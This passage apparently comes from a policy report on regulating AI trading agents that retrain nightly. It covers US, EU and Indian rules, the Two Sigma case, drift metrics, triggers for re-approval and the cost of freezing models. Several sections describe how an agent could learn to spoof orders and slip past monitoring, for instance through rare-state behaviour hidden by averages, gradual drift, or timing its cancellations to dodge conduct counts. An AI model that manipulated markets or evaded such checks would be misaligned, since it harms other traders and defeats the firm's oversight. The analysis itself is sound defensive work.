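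CFTC Regulation 1.11 requires futures brokers to have policies on the "use, supervision, maintenance, testing, and inspection of automated trading programs". Unlike the risk principles, it explicitly mentions testing. It does not cover firms that trade only their own money, because they are not futures brokers.

### Guidance for banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank supervisor, issued the model-risk guidance known as SR 11-7, which American banks followed until the supervisors replaced it on 17 April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads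 to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance recommends that banks generally validate a model before its first use. The timing of later validation depends on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes", so a bank could reasonably conclude that a model retrained every night needs more frequent checks than one with fixed weights. However, the guidance does not define a material change or set a schedule. It mentions recalibration mainly as a remedy for a model whose performance has deteriorated, but recalibrating a trading agent every night might itself introduce the problem.

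The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because it considers them new and quickly changing, but it still covers other AI models. A learned price forecast in a bank's trading system would normally be covered. An agent that chooses its own orders might not be, because the guidance does not define "agentic" and a bank could plausibly apply that word to such a system. The Financial Markets Standards Board argues in support of existing controls that guidance on model risk applies regardless of technology. The exclusion weakens that argument, at least in the United States, because it leaves out some of the systems that act most independently.

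The guidance does not focus on manipulation. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a profitable spoof has none for the bank until someone detects it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the supervisors planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | What counts as a change | Re-testing | Main concern |
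|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Brokers and dealers with market access | Not defined | Annual review of controls, no express duty to re-test an algorithm | Malfunction and rule-breaking, including manipulation |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges and some other market systems | Material system changes | Covers their own systems, not members' algorithms | Malfunction |
| FINRA Rule 3110 and Notice 15-09 | FINRA members | New or materially changed code, "material" not defined | Testing procedures required, details mostly suggested | Malfunction and manipulation |
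| FINRA developer registration | Staff who design or significantly modify strategies, and their supervisors | Significant modification | None | Staff knowledge and accountability |
| Regulation AT (withdrawn) | Certain firms trading futures by algorithm | Any change to code or related systems | Before use | Malfunction and manipulation |
| CFTC risk principles | Futures exchanges | Not defined | No express duty for trading firms | Disruption |
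| SR 26-2 | Mainly large banks, not enforceable | Not defined | Depends partly on how often and how far the model changes | Financial loss |

### Two Sigma and changes that no person makes

In January 2025, the SEC issued an order against the investment manager Two Sigma, where an employee had altered the parameters of live models without authorisation. It sued the employee in September. This case is a closer parallel to retraining than Knight's mistake because it involved changes to model parameters rather than code.

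The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Two Sigma employee Jian Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models that the firm used to predict how securities would perform. The changes allegedly made the models largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while Wu, who received millions of dollars in extra pay, told the firm that their forecasts were unique. According to the SEC, Two Sigma's clients bought and sold securities in amounts the firm had not intended, and some of them lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day.

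If the allegations are right, unauthorised settings guided real trades for 21 months. A firm that reviews every line of code but lets a developer freely edit the model's parameters has left much of its trading policy outside change control. Learned weights are also parameters, so the firm in the running example should restrict who can replace the weights file and check each morning that the live file is the one its training job produced.

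But these precautions would not stop the agent from learning to spoof. The training job is allowed to change the weights, so the access log would show an authorized program updating the correct file every night. The SEC accused Wu of fraud because he allegedly deceived his employer. No one lies about an automatic update, so the SEC would have to argue instead that the firm's controls were inadequate, as it did with Knight.

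Checking the models' output might have exposed the changes at Two Sigma sooner. If the altered models were copying others, their forecasts should have become unusually similar, and the firm could have measured that similarity without knowing who had edited what. The same approach can work for a model that changes by itself, but the firm has to choose the right measurement. Comparing an agent's price forecasts, for example, would reveal little about whether it had started placing large bids and cancelling them.

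## Deciding when a retrained model needs new approval

A firm that retrains its agent every night needs a trigger, a condition that determines which new versions must pass the full tests and be approved again before they trade. A trigger that fires every night would require the firm in the running example to approve about 250 versions a year, while one that never fires would let the first approval cover every later version, however much the agent has changed.

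### What can set off a re-test

The simplest trigger for re-testing is an event, meaning any retraining, prompt edit or change of supplier. ESMA's list of changes works this way, naming kinds of modification without setting a minimum size. An inspector can audit an event trigger by comparing counts, since 250 retrainings should produce 250 test reports. But a person or program has to record each event, so both the trigger and the audit miss a supplier's unannounced update or a change in how rivals react. For an agent that learns online, every update is an event, so the agent would need re-testing all day.

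A calendar trigger, such as the annual validation in RTS 6, requires no event to set it off. Scheduled tests will eventually detect drift from any cause, including causes that leave the model's weights unchanged, provided the tests use recent market conditions. They detect nothing between test dates, so if a behaviour becomes one percentage point more likely each trading night, its probability can rise by 21 points between monthly tests.

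The firm could instead measure how far the weights have moved. This takes seconds and needs no market data, but the distance between weights is a poor guide to how the agent will trade. Reordering the units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. A tiny change in weights can also flip a decision when the agent's value estimates for two actions, such as honest quoting and spoofing, are almost equal. A firm that rents its model can't use this measure because it doesn't have the weights.

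The firm also can't judge a new version by its training data. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a problem called churn in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Churn occurs when training on one batch of situations unexpectedly changes the network's outputs in situations outside the batch. Retraining on a week of calm trading data could therefore change what the agent does in a crash.

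An output trigger avoids these problems by comparing what two versions would do in the same situations. It ignores weight changes that don't affect the agent's actions, works on rented models, and covers prompts and memory if the firm compares whole configurations. It misses differences in any situation the firm left out of the comparison, as well as changes in other traders.

Finally, a conduct trigger is based on what the agent does in a market, such as how often and when it cancels large orders. Of the five triggers, this is the closest to what the law prohibits, and it can detect manipulation that arises because rivals have changed. But the firm can observe live conduct only after a version starts trading, which is too late to decide whether to release it. Before release, the firm has to observe the agent in a simulated market, and the reliability of the result depends on how realistic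 the simulation is.

### Measuring a change in outputs

Write π₀(a|s) for the probability that the tested baseline takes action a in market state s, and π₁(a|s) for the same probability in the new version. The total variation distance between them in that state is

D(s) = ½ Σₐ |π₁(a|s) − π₀(a|s)|

The distance is 0 if the two versions behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common. The sum is halved because any probability taken from one action is added to another, so the sum counts it twice.

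Suppose that in one state the baseline places a small bid with probability 0.70, waits with probability 0.25 and places a large bid with probability 0.05. In the new version the probabilities are 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09. The distance is ½(0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.04, so no action or group of actions has become more or less likely by more than 0.04.

The firm replays a fixed set of N recorded states through both versions and takes the average:

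D̄ = (1/N) Σₛ D(s)

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two formulas to study how quickly learning agents change. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, D(s) can only be 0 or 1, and the average is the share of states in which the action changed. The set of states has to stay fixed during a comparison, because otherwise a change in the market would look like a change in the agent.

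The firm may not be able to read action probabilities directly from an agent built on a language model, so it has to estimate them by running the agent many times in each state. Sampling error inflates the measured distance between versions. Suppose two identical versions choose between two actions with equal probability. If the firm runs each version 100 times in every state, the measured distance will average about 0.056, although the true distance is zero. The firm can measure this error by comparing two batches of runs from the same version, and it needs more runs if the error is near the firm's limit for the distance.

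Banks have a more familiar tool, the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. Banks use it to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a model. If q is the old share of cases in each group and p is the new share,

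PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats a population stability index under 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives 0.25 as the upper cut-off. In that paper, du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population that had shifted by about that much, and 27.5% of their test data sets still scored below 0.25. These limits are conventions, which the paper describes as hard to justify statistically. Significance tests are an alternative, but with a large enough sample they flag even trivial differences, so a firm that replays a million states every night would probably find a significant change each time.

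The PSI is a poor measure of change in a spoofing agent for two reasons. First, rare actions contribute little to it. If large bids go from 1% of the agent's actions to 3%, the index is only about 0.02, and they would have to exceed 6% for it to reach 0.1. Second, the index usually compares overall proportions, so opposite changes can cancel. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn of a similar effect in lending, where one shift raises borrowers' estimated risk, another lowers it, and an analyst who looks only at the average concludes that nothing has changed. An agent might place more large bids when it has shares to sell and fewer when it wants to buy, which would change the purpose of the bids but not their overall proportion. The total variation distance would capture both changes, because it compares the versions state by state and ignores the sign of each difference.

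### Small changes in one direction

Suppose the firm sets a limit of 0.05 on the average distance and runs the full tests when a version exceeds it. Suppose also that each night's retraining moves one percentage point of probability from waiting to placing a large bid in every state in the set. If the firm compares each version with the one before, it will measure a distance of 0.01 every night and never run the full tests again.

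The distance from the tested baseline grows by 0.01 each night. It reaches the limit of 0.05 on the fifth night and passes it on the sixth, when it is 0.06. By then, the share of decisions in which the agent places a large bid is 6 percentage points higher than when the firm tested the agent.

The general rule is the triangle inequality:

D̄(π₀, πₙ) ≤ D̄(π₀, π₁) + D̄(π₁, π₂) + … + D̄(πₙ₋₁, πₙ)

The distance from the baseline is at most the sum of the nightly distances, and equals it when every change goes the same way. A firm that allowed changes of just under 0.05 a night could therefore replace its entire policy in 21 nights without a test. If each nightly change were 0.01 and equally likely to go either way, the typical distance after n nights would be 0.01√n, which reaches the 0.05 limit after 25 nights. The one-directional case is realistic because retraining keeps pushing the policy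 towards whatever earns more.

Adding up the nightly distances can't replace a comparison with the baseline, because when a change later reverses, the sum counts both the change and its reversal. Schaul and colleagues calculated that a common type of agent changed its preferred action about a million times in each state while learning to play Atari games, yet the distance between its first and last policies can't exceed 1.

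Their measurements also cast doubt on the limit of 0.05. A single learning update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped improving, each update changed about 5% of preferred actions. If a trading agent behaved like this, every night's retraining would exceed the limit, and the firm would learn very little from the alarm.

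Continued training may change some trading agents' policies less than others. Schaul and colleagues found that policy change dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, and that it was smaller when the best action was further ahead of the second best. Before a firm can choose a sensible limit on policy change, it needs to know how much its own agent's policy changes when the training data stays the same. It could retrain the baseline several times on the same data, changing only the random order of the examples, and measure how far apart the resulting policies are. If that distance exceeds the limit, the firm should make training more stable before using the limit to trigger new approval, since raising the limit would also hide real drift.

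When a new version passes its tests, it becomes the baseline and drift is counted from zero again. An agent drifting by 0.01 a night would then go through the full tests every sixth night, or about 42 times a year, each time only slightly different from the last version that passed. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent has changed much since the last approved version will approve all 42. The pass mark for manipulation therefore has to stay fixed when the baseline moves, and the firm should also keep the first approved version for comparison.

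### Manipulation in rare moments

An average can hide a large change even when the firm uses the right baseline. Suppose the new version behaves exactly like the baseline in 99.5% of states and completely differently in the other 0.5%. No state can contribute a distance of more than 1, so

D̄ ≤ 0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.005

which is a tenth of the limit. Those few states might be the moments when the agent has shares to sell, the spread is wide and a false bid would move the price. If the agent makes 20,000 decisions a day and spoofs in all of them, it will spoof about 100 times a day without setting off the trigger.

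Researchers do have good reasons to average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the average distance, taken over the states that the old policy visits, to limit how far a new policy's total reward can stray from a simple estimate. The largest possible error is

2γε D̄ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount the agent applies to each later step and ε depends on how much the new policy can gain or lose in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and D̄ = 0.005, the formula gives 99ε. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. Still, a small average distance is compatible with a large change in profit when the agent looks many steps ahead, as a spoofer has to.

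A firm could use the largest distance in any state instead of the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) notes that this maximum is always at least as large as the average, so it would certainly register a complete change in 0.5% of states, but it would also register one in a single state out of a million. An agent with even a little churn would fail every night, and the firm would in effect be using an event trigger again.

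It works better to give more weight to the states where manipulation pays:

D̄w = Σₛ w(s) D(s)

where the weights w(s) add up to 1. If the rare states carry half the total weight, the distance in the example rises from 0.005 to 0.5, ten times the limit. Separate limits for each group of states would be easier to interpret, because the firm could see at once which group had changed.

The firm has to know which states those are. It can train a copy of the agent to spoof in a simulated market, as Byrd did, and record the states in which the copy spoofs. The firm should then collect such states deliberately. If a kind of state makes up 0.1% of trading, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of containing none.

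Recorded states are also incomplete because they depend on what the baseline did. If the baseline never placed a large bid while it had shares to sell, the recording has no state in which such a bid is waiting in the book. The replay can then show that the new version would place the bid, but not whether it would cancel the bid after selling. The firm needs simulated states to test the rest of the sequence.

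### Adding measures of conduct

Even a well-weighted distance does not show whether a change is good or bad. If the baseline agent places large bids 5% of the time in some state, a retrained version that never places them is as far from the baseline as one that places them 10% of the time. To tell the two apart, the firm has to measure the conduct it is worried about.

A firm can check for spoofing by counting the large orders that the agent cancels within a second before or after trading on the opposite side. A spoofer may withdraw its false bid just before it sells, once the price has moved, so that nobody can fill the bid, or it may wait until the sale has gone through. Honest market makers also produce some of these cancellations, so the firm should run the old and retrained versions in the same simulated market and compare their counts.

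Suppose the baseline makes 100 such cancellations in a simulated day for honest reasons. The version that spoofs in 0.5% of its 20,000 decisions adds about 100 more. If the cancellations are roughly independent, chance would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30, so a doubling stands out after one day. The unweighted distance for the same change was 0.005.

Other counts could cover other schemes, such as a long run of small purchases followed by one large sale, or trades between the firm's own orders. Each count detects only the pattern its designer had in mind. The firm should also keep these counts out of the agent's training, or the agent may learn to avoid detection, for example by waiting 1.1 seconds before cancelling an order.

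The measure used to decide whether a retrained version needs new approval should therefore combine these conduct counts with the version's distance from the tested baseline, giving more weight to states where manipulation is profitable. Testing on a fixed schedule is still necessary to cover changes that nobody recorded as events.

### India's re-registration rule

European regulators leave firms to judge which changes are material. India has gone further for algorithms offered to retail investors. In *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), requires brokers to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm and to seek approval for "any modification or change to the approved algos". The exchanges test algorithms in simulation, and every order carries an identifier that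 lets the exchange stop a single algorithm.

The rules are stricter for a black-box algorithm, which SEBI defines as one whose workings or logic the user cannot see. The provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each such algorithm. The provider must also register the algorithm afresh and write a new report "in case of any change in the logic governing the algo". The rule sets no minimum size of change and is not limited to "material" changes.

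SEBI does not define "logic", so it is unclear whether retraining requires fresh registration. A provider could argue that the logic is the model's design and training routine, which stay the same every night. But SEBI describes a transparent algorithm as one whose "logic, decision making processes and underlying rules" are open to the user, and a learned model's weights largely determine those rules. If new weights count as new logic, a provider that retrained nightly would need about 250 registrations and 250 research reports a year. It would be harder to argue that retraining falls outside the separate duty to seek approval for any modification, although SEBI left the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs re-approval. An older circular from the National Stock Exchange (NSE) also required the exchange's prior approval for changes to an approved algorithm.

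SEBI first planned to apply the rules from August 2025, then moved the date to October, and finally gave brokers who weren't ready a series of milestones, with the framework covering all brokers from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). The black-box category is in use. In January 2026, NSE provisionally admitted a Hyderabad company to supply both transparent and black-box algorithms (*Algo Provider*, 2026). SEBI may yet clarify how the rules apply to models that learn. In October it was still finalising guidelines on responsible AI (Business Standard, *Sebi reviews short selling, SLB rules; plans AI sandbox, bond market-making*, 2026).

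One clear advantage of India's system over the European one is that the firm making a change doesn't decide alone whether it matters. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) adds that providers' algorithms must run on the broker's servers, so the broker can notice a new file. The disadvantage is that the text treats a corrected typing error and a new trading strategy alike. The rules are also for retail trading through brokers, so they would not apply to the market maker in the running example, which trades with its own money.

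### Self-set limits, routine approvals and evasion

A firm that sets its own limit has an incentive to set it high. It can also set a low limit but make the measurement insensitive. In the three-action example above, the distance was 0.04 because probability moved from small bids to large ones. If the firm puts all bids in one category, the probability of a bid is 0.75 in both versions and the distance falls to zero. A regulator that fixed the limit at 0.05 for every firm would achieve little unless it also checked the categories and the states.

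ESMA's approach to order limits could partly serve as a model for setting the triggers for new approval. A firm chooses the level of its hard blocks, which stop an order outright, but ESMA expects it to document how it sets them and to involve risk and compliance staff as well as traders. Traders may not override the blocks by themselves. A supervisor could also ask the firm to train a copy of its agent to spoof, mix it in among ordinary retrained versions, and show that the trigger fires on the copy. This would test the limit, the states and the categories together without the supervisor having to choose any of them. The firm would need several such copies, because a test with one kind of spoofing doesn't show that the trigger would catch other kinds of manipulation.

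Triggers that fire often have the opposite weakness, because people stop reading what they approve every day. Suppose an agent retrains about 250 times a year, one of those versions is manipulative, and the trigger fires on 90% of manipulative versions and 5% of honest ones. The reviewer will get about 13 alarms a year, which is manageable, and roughly one in 15 will be real. If the trigger fires on every retraining, the reviewer has to go through 250 approvals to find the same version.

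This objection is persuasive against requiring a signature for every version, but much weaker against measuring every version, because automatic tests don't become less reliable with repetition. ESMA recommends soft blocks for orders, which warn staff at a lower level than the hard limit and preferably require someone to respond. A trigger could similarly have two levels, with further automatic tests at the lower one and a person's approval at the higher. Firms could also agree some changes in advance, so that only unexpected ones reach a reviewer.

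Strict triggers may also lead firms to change parts of the system that no one measures. A firm whose trading model needs approval after each retraining could freeze that model and retrain the price forecast that feeds it, or let the agent learn through its memory. It could also divide the agent into five modules and apply the limit to each. If a change in one module alters the agent's actions by at most 0.04, each change stays within a limit of 0.05, but together the five can alter the actions by as much as 0.20. ESMA similarly warns that without a common definition of a strategy, some firms may treat many instruments and venues as one strategy while others claim to have thousands.

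Some people in India may be seeking the lighter regulatory category. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they exceed NSE's threshold of 10 orders per second. In November, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that NSE had warned brokers and algorithm providers against classing ordinary retail clients as "tech-savvy" investors, a label meant for people who program their own algorithms. The report doesn't establish how common the practice is or whether the motive was to avoid registration. Brokers must get a signed undertaking from each client given that label or face a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, capped at ₹100,000, so each omission after the twentieth adds no further penalty. An order-rate threshold is also a poor filter for manipulation, because a spoof can consist of two orders and a cancellation.

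The best protection against evasion is to measure the orders that leave the firm, whichever part of the system produced the change. The replay then takes more work, because the firm has to run its recorded states through the forecasts, prompts, memory and rented models together, in the configuration that will trade the next morning. It also has to keep a working copy of the entire baseline system for comparison.

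## Freezing the model after testing, and what that costs

A firm that cannot test and approve a new version of its agent every night can release new versions less often. Under frozen deployment, it runs a model with fixed weights until a new version passes the tests and receives approval. If the firm in the running example froze its agent for three months at a time, it would run the full tests four times a year instead of about 250, and its test report would describe the weights the agent was trading with. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which deals with language models that learn after release, names "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such learning, ahead of computing time.

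Freezing also interrupts an agent's ability to learn manipulation from live trading, because for three months profit from a false bid can't change its weights. This learning resumes at the next release if the firm trains the new version on the old one's live orders. Freezing therefore slows the learning and adds a test before each release, but leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. An agent's behaviour can change even while its weights stay the same, so the firm also has to control its prompts and memory.

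### What stays fixed

The simplest way to freeze a deployed agent is to update it only on scheduled release dates. The firm can still retrain every night for research, but the live agent keeps its weights until the next release. If releases are quarterly, each one will probably change the agent much more than a nightly update would, because it includes three months of learning.

A firm can also freeze most of the model and leave a small part free to adapt. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents in which some layers of the neural network stay fixed while training keeps adjusting the others. Whether such an agent still counts as frozen depends on what the adjustable part can do. Testers can try the whole range before release if that part is a single number that sets the agent's spread between 2 and 6 cents. But a layer of the network may contain thousands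 of weights that help the agent choose between an honest quote and a false bid, and testers can't cover every combination.

*Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts* (2026) describes a system that briefly trains its model on recent data before each forecast and restores the original weights afterwards. Small changes can't accumulate because every period starts from the same baseline. However, nobody has tested the temporary version that makes the forecast.

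In the strictest form of freezing, a firm uses learning only in research. Hall suggested in 2024 that firms might use deep learning to find new trading signals and then build them into more traditional, predictable algorithms. He understood this to be a current practice but gave no figures. For example, a researcher might learn from a neural network that a pattern in the order book comes before price rises, and write a rule that raises both quotes by one cent when the pattern appears. This rule cannot turn into spoofing by itself, but the firm gives up anything the network learned that can't be written as a rule.

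At least one large bank has moved towards simpler models for commercial reasons. According to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank launched a deep neural network for executing currency orders in 2019 and later replaced it with simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. The switch doesn't show that the new models stay frozen between approvals.

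### Who has proposed freezing

Hall's suggestion is about as close as anyone has come to proposing that trading firms freeze their models, and he offered it as a safer strategy rather than a rule. The debate about freezing comes mainly from medicine. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between a "locked" regime, which permits only the version the regulator reviewed, and an "adaptive" one, which permits an algorithm that changes with conditions. *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues) applies the same choice to businesses in general and mentions investment losses among the possible harms.

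*Artificial intelligence and the future of financial regulation* reports the objection that formal approval, sometimes by the board, becomes impractical when an algorithm changes within seconds or milliseconds. That is true, but it is equally an argument for slowing the algorithm down. The objection succeeds only if learning that fast is worth more than the approval.

Industry practice also leans against strict freezing. A statement of good practice by FMSB (2024) covers material changes to the models inside trading algorithms. Deloitte's *Managing model risk in electronic trading algorithms* summarises it as allowing a firm that updates a model because market conditions have changed to validate it after the update, provided that the firm reviews the impact and has controls in place. This exception makes sense in an emergency, when the old model is losing money, but it would cover nearly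 every release of an agent that retrains every night to keep up with the market.

### Why a fixed model loses its edge

A trading model's edge is the profit it can expect, before costs, from predicting or pricing better than other traders. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) describes several ways an edge disappears. Competitors who train similar models on similar data find the same signal, and the price moves before the first firm can trade on it. The firm's own trading also changes the market that produced the signal, for instance when other algorithms learn to anticipate its orders. Finally, firms adopt better models in response to one another, so a model that isn't updated falls behind its competitors.

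An edge can also vanish because of a regime change, a lasting change in how prices behave. A market maker's model might learn in calm months that prices usually return to their old level after a large sale. If bad economic news then keeps prices falling for weeks, the frozen model will keep buying too early.

To estimate what freezing costs, suppose that a new version starts with an edge of 1, which then decays at a constant rate λ, so that after t months it is e^(−λt). If the firm replaces each version after T months, and each replacement restores the full edge, the average share of the edge lost is

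1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The rate λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, which is the time the edge takes to fall by half. When λT is small, the loss is roughly λT/2, so halving T, the time between releases, halves the loss.

| Half-life of the edge | Nightly release | Monthly release | Three-month release | Yearly release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| 3 months | 0.5% | 11% | 28% | 66% |
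| 12 months | 0.1% | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| 5 years | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 7% |

A three-month freeze therefore does little harm to a slow strategy but can ruin a fast one. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* suggests that a signal's edge has a half-life of five to seven years when few firms use AI to find it, falling to less than 18 months once many do. These are stylised figures for a theoretical life cycle. With an 18-month half-life, a strategy frozen for three months would lose about 6% of its edge.

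Profit falls by a larger percentage than edge because trading costs don't shrink as the model ages. Suppose fees and other costs take half of a new version's edge. With a 12-month half-life and a release every three months, the average edge falls from 1 to 0.92, but profit falls from 0.5 to 0.42, a loss of 16%. With a one-month half-life, the average edge is 0.42, which is less than the costs, so the firm would lose money over the quarter unless it stopped trading after the first month.

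### How fast trading signals have decayed

The best-known measurements concern signals for positions that investors hold for months. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less after the original data ended, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that statistical flukes in the original papers could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published results.

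*AlphaAgent* (2025) also found decay. It tracked several established kinds of signal on 500 Chinese stocks over five years, and their correlation with later returns fell from 0.022–0.036 to about zero. The paper's own system uses a language model to search for less common patterns, and the correlation for its signals stayed at about 0.02. Decay may therefore depend on how many other traders use a signal.

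These figures overstate the cost of freezing because they count the whole lost edge, including any part that retraining would not restore. If competitors' trading has eliminated an opportunity, retraining on last week's data won't bring it back. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) estimated how much traders could have earned, relative to risk, from the signals of large pretrained forecasting models. The estimate fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, even assuming the best possible fine-tuning. The cost model above assumes that every release restores the full edge, so if retraining recovers only half of the loss, freezing costs about half as much as the table suggests.

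### What retraining recovers

Trading the same period with a fixed model and an updated one directly shows the effect of freezing. *QuantBench* (2025) did this for US stocks from 2021 to 2023, updating its model every three, six or twelve months or not at all. Updating every three months gave the best results and never updating gave the worst. In another experiment, QuantBench trained one model 40 times with different random starting points and the results varied widely, so some of the difference between update schedules could be luck.

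Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, got a more mixed result with agents that choose their own trades. They trained five kinds of agent on daily data for 20 large US companies from 2000 to 2018 and let them trade in 2019 and 2020. One copy of each agent kept its weights fixed, while the other retrained before each stretch of trading on all the data up to that point. Retraining raised one agent's annual return from 20.5% to 29.8%, gave two others smaller gains and made almost no difference to a fourth. It lowered the fifth agent's return from 55.5% to 29.8%.

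The five agents returned an average of 37% a year when fixed and 35% when retrained. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of volatility, fell with retraining for three of the five. Wang and Zhang think the fifth agent did worse because its settings, which they had tuned for a single round of training, didn't suit every later round. A firm that automates retraining would face the same problem, since nobody retunes the settings each night. The experiment covers only two unusual years, with one run per agent, and the reported returns don't appear to be net of trading costs.

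The closest study to the running example uses order books. Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, forecast whether the price of a cryptocurrency future would rise, fall or barely move over the next five minutes. The test replayed 48 weeks of data from the exchange Binance, covering eight cryptocurrencies and two types of contract. Dutta compared four ways of updating the same model:

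- The first made small continuous adjustments to the final layer and the scaling of the inputs, while the rest of the network stayed fixed.
- The second also refitted the whole network on the previous four weeks of data at scheduled dates and released the result immediately.
- The third waited a week after each refit and then released the new version regardless of how it had done.
- The last used that week to compare the new version with the one in service, and released it only if it had forecast better by a small margin.

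The selective method did best, and it released only 114 of 528 refitted versions. Immediate scheduled replacement did worst, scoring about 0.1% worse than the model that was never fully refitted. The score penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome, and lower is better. Guessing that all three outcomes are equally likely would score about 1.099, and the models scored about 1.064, so the 0.1% shortfall was about 3% of their advantage over guessing. Dutta measured forecasts, not profits after costs, and did not include a completely frozen model.

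The difference was much larger in a stress test in the same study, where Dutta applied the refitting procedure to a type of network it didn't suit. Immediate replacement scored 12.65, far worse than guessing, while the continuously adjusted model scored 1.071. Ordinary validation before release had repeatedly favoured the bad versions. The selective method rejected 236 of 240 versions and stayed at 1.071. For a firm that releases a new version every night without looking at it, one broken training run could cost more than leaving the model unchanged for months.

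Dasari's *When to Retrain* (2026), a study outside trading, helps explain these results. It reports 3,933 experiments on artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults, with limits on the number of retrainings and a delay before each new version took effect. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, its accuracy after a shift in the data varied by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the retraining schedule. Retraining at fixed intervals beat retraining only after signs of trouble when the shift was sudden or gradual, and did worse only when old conditions kept returning. When the model instead made a small adjustment after every observation, no schedule did noticeably better than never retraining. That result applies to simple linear models that receive the right answer immediately, which is nearly the case when forecasting prices five minutes ahead.

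In retail, by contrast, frequent updating seems to bring little benefit. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found, across two datasets with more than 43,000 sales series in total, that less frequent retraining did not harm accuracy and sometimes improved it. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that forecasts also stay stable with less frequent retraining, and that computing costs can fall by up to 75%. But a trading model will probably lose accuracy sooner, because other traders, unlike shoppers, look for forecasting mistakes they can profit from.

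The studies suggest that small, frequent adjustments recover much of what a frozen model loses, but continuous learning is also the hardest kind to certify. The firm in the running example could split its agent into two parts. A forecasting model would keep learning and produce a single number, the expected price change. A frozen policy would turn that number into orders. Before release, testers would run the policy on the full range of forecasts in many states of the order book. The split works only if the forecast is a single bounded number, and the firm would still have to check the orders that the two parts produce together.

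### Measuring the cost for one's own agent

A firm that already retrains every night can easily estimate its model's half-life, because it has hundreds of old versions. It can run versions that are one day, one month and three months old on the same recent trading days and compare their forecasts. If the three-month-old version forecasts almost as well as yesterday's, freezing the model will reduce accuracy only slightly.

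If an agent chooses its own orders, some of a newer version's extra profit may come from manipulation, and the firm can't count the loss of that profit as a cost of freezing. A replay of recorded prices mostly leaves such profit out. If newer versions earn much more than older ones in live trading but not in the replay, the firm should find out why before it releases another version.

### When the frozen model is the danger

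A frozen model can do harm when the market changes. Hall gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Its risk calculations left out earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. He concludes that a trading algorithm may fail when the market shifts suddenly and it can't adjust.

An agent that retrains each night after the close can't adapt during a 20-minute crash any more than one that retrains every quarter. The agent in the example also learns only from the last 60 trading days, so after a calm quarter its training data contain no crash. A frozen model trained on 20 years of prices might cope better. Nightly retraining helps with market regimes that last for weeks, once there are enough new data to learn from.

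Not every change in the data harms a frozen model, either. In a set of card payments that Dasari considered using to study fraud detection, 190 of 428 inputs had clearly shifted by the second half, but the model's performance did not consistently fall.

A frozen agent cannot adapt when rivals learn how it behaves. If a competitor discovers that the agent raises its quotes whenever large bids appear, the competitor can exploit this until the next release. A firm that freezes its agent therefore needs a quick way to switch to a simpler tested strategy or stop trading, and a faster approval process for urgent corrections.

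### Who bears the cost

A firm that trades with its own money bears the lost profit itself, but not all of that profit is a loss to society. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* argues that competition leads firms to overinvest in AI until their combined edge is zero. Rivals' learning is one reason an edge decays, so if every firm had to freeze its models, each would lose less than the cost model predicts. A firm that froze alone would lose the full amount. This favours a common rule over voluntary restraint, provided the rule covers the firms competing in the same market.

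When a bank or broker executes clients' orders with an outdated algorithm, the clients get slightly worse prices. They are unlikely to notice, because prices also vary for many other reasons.

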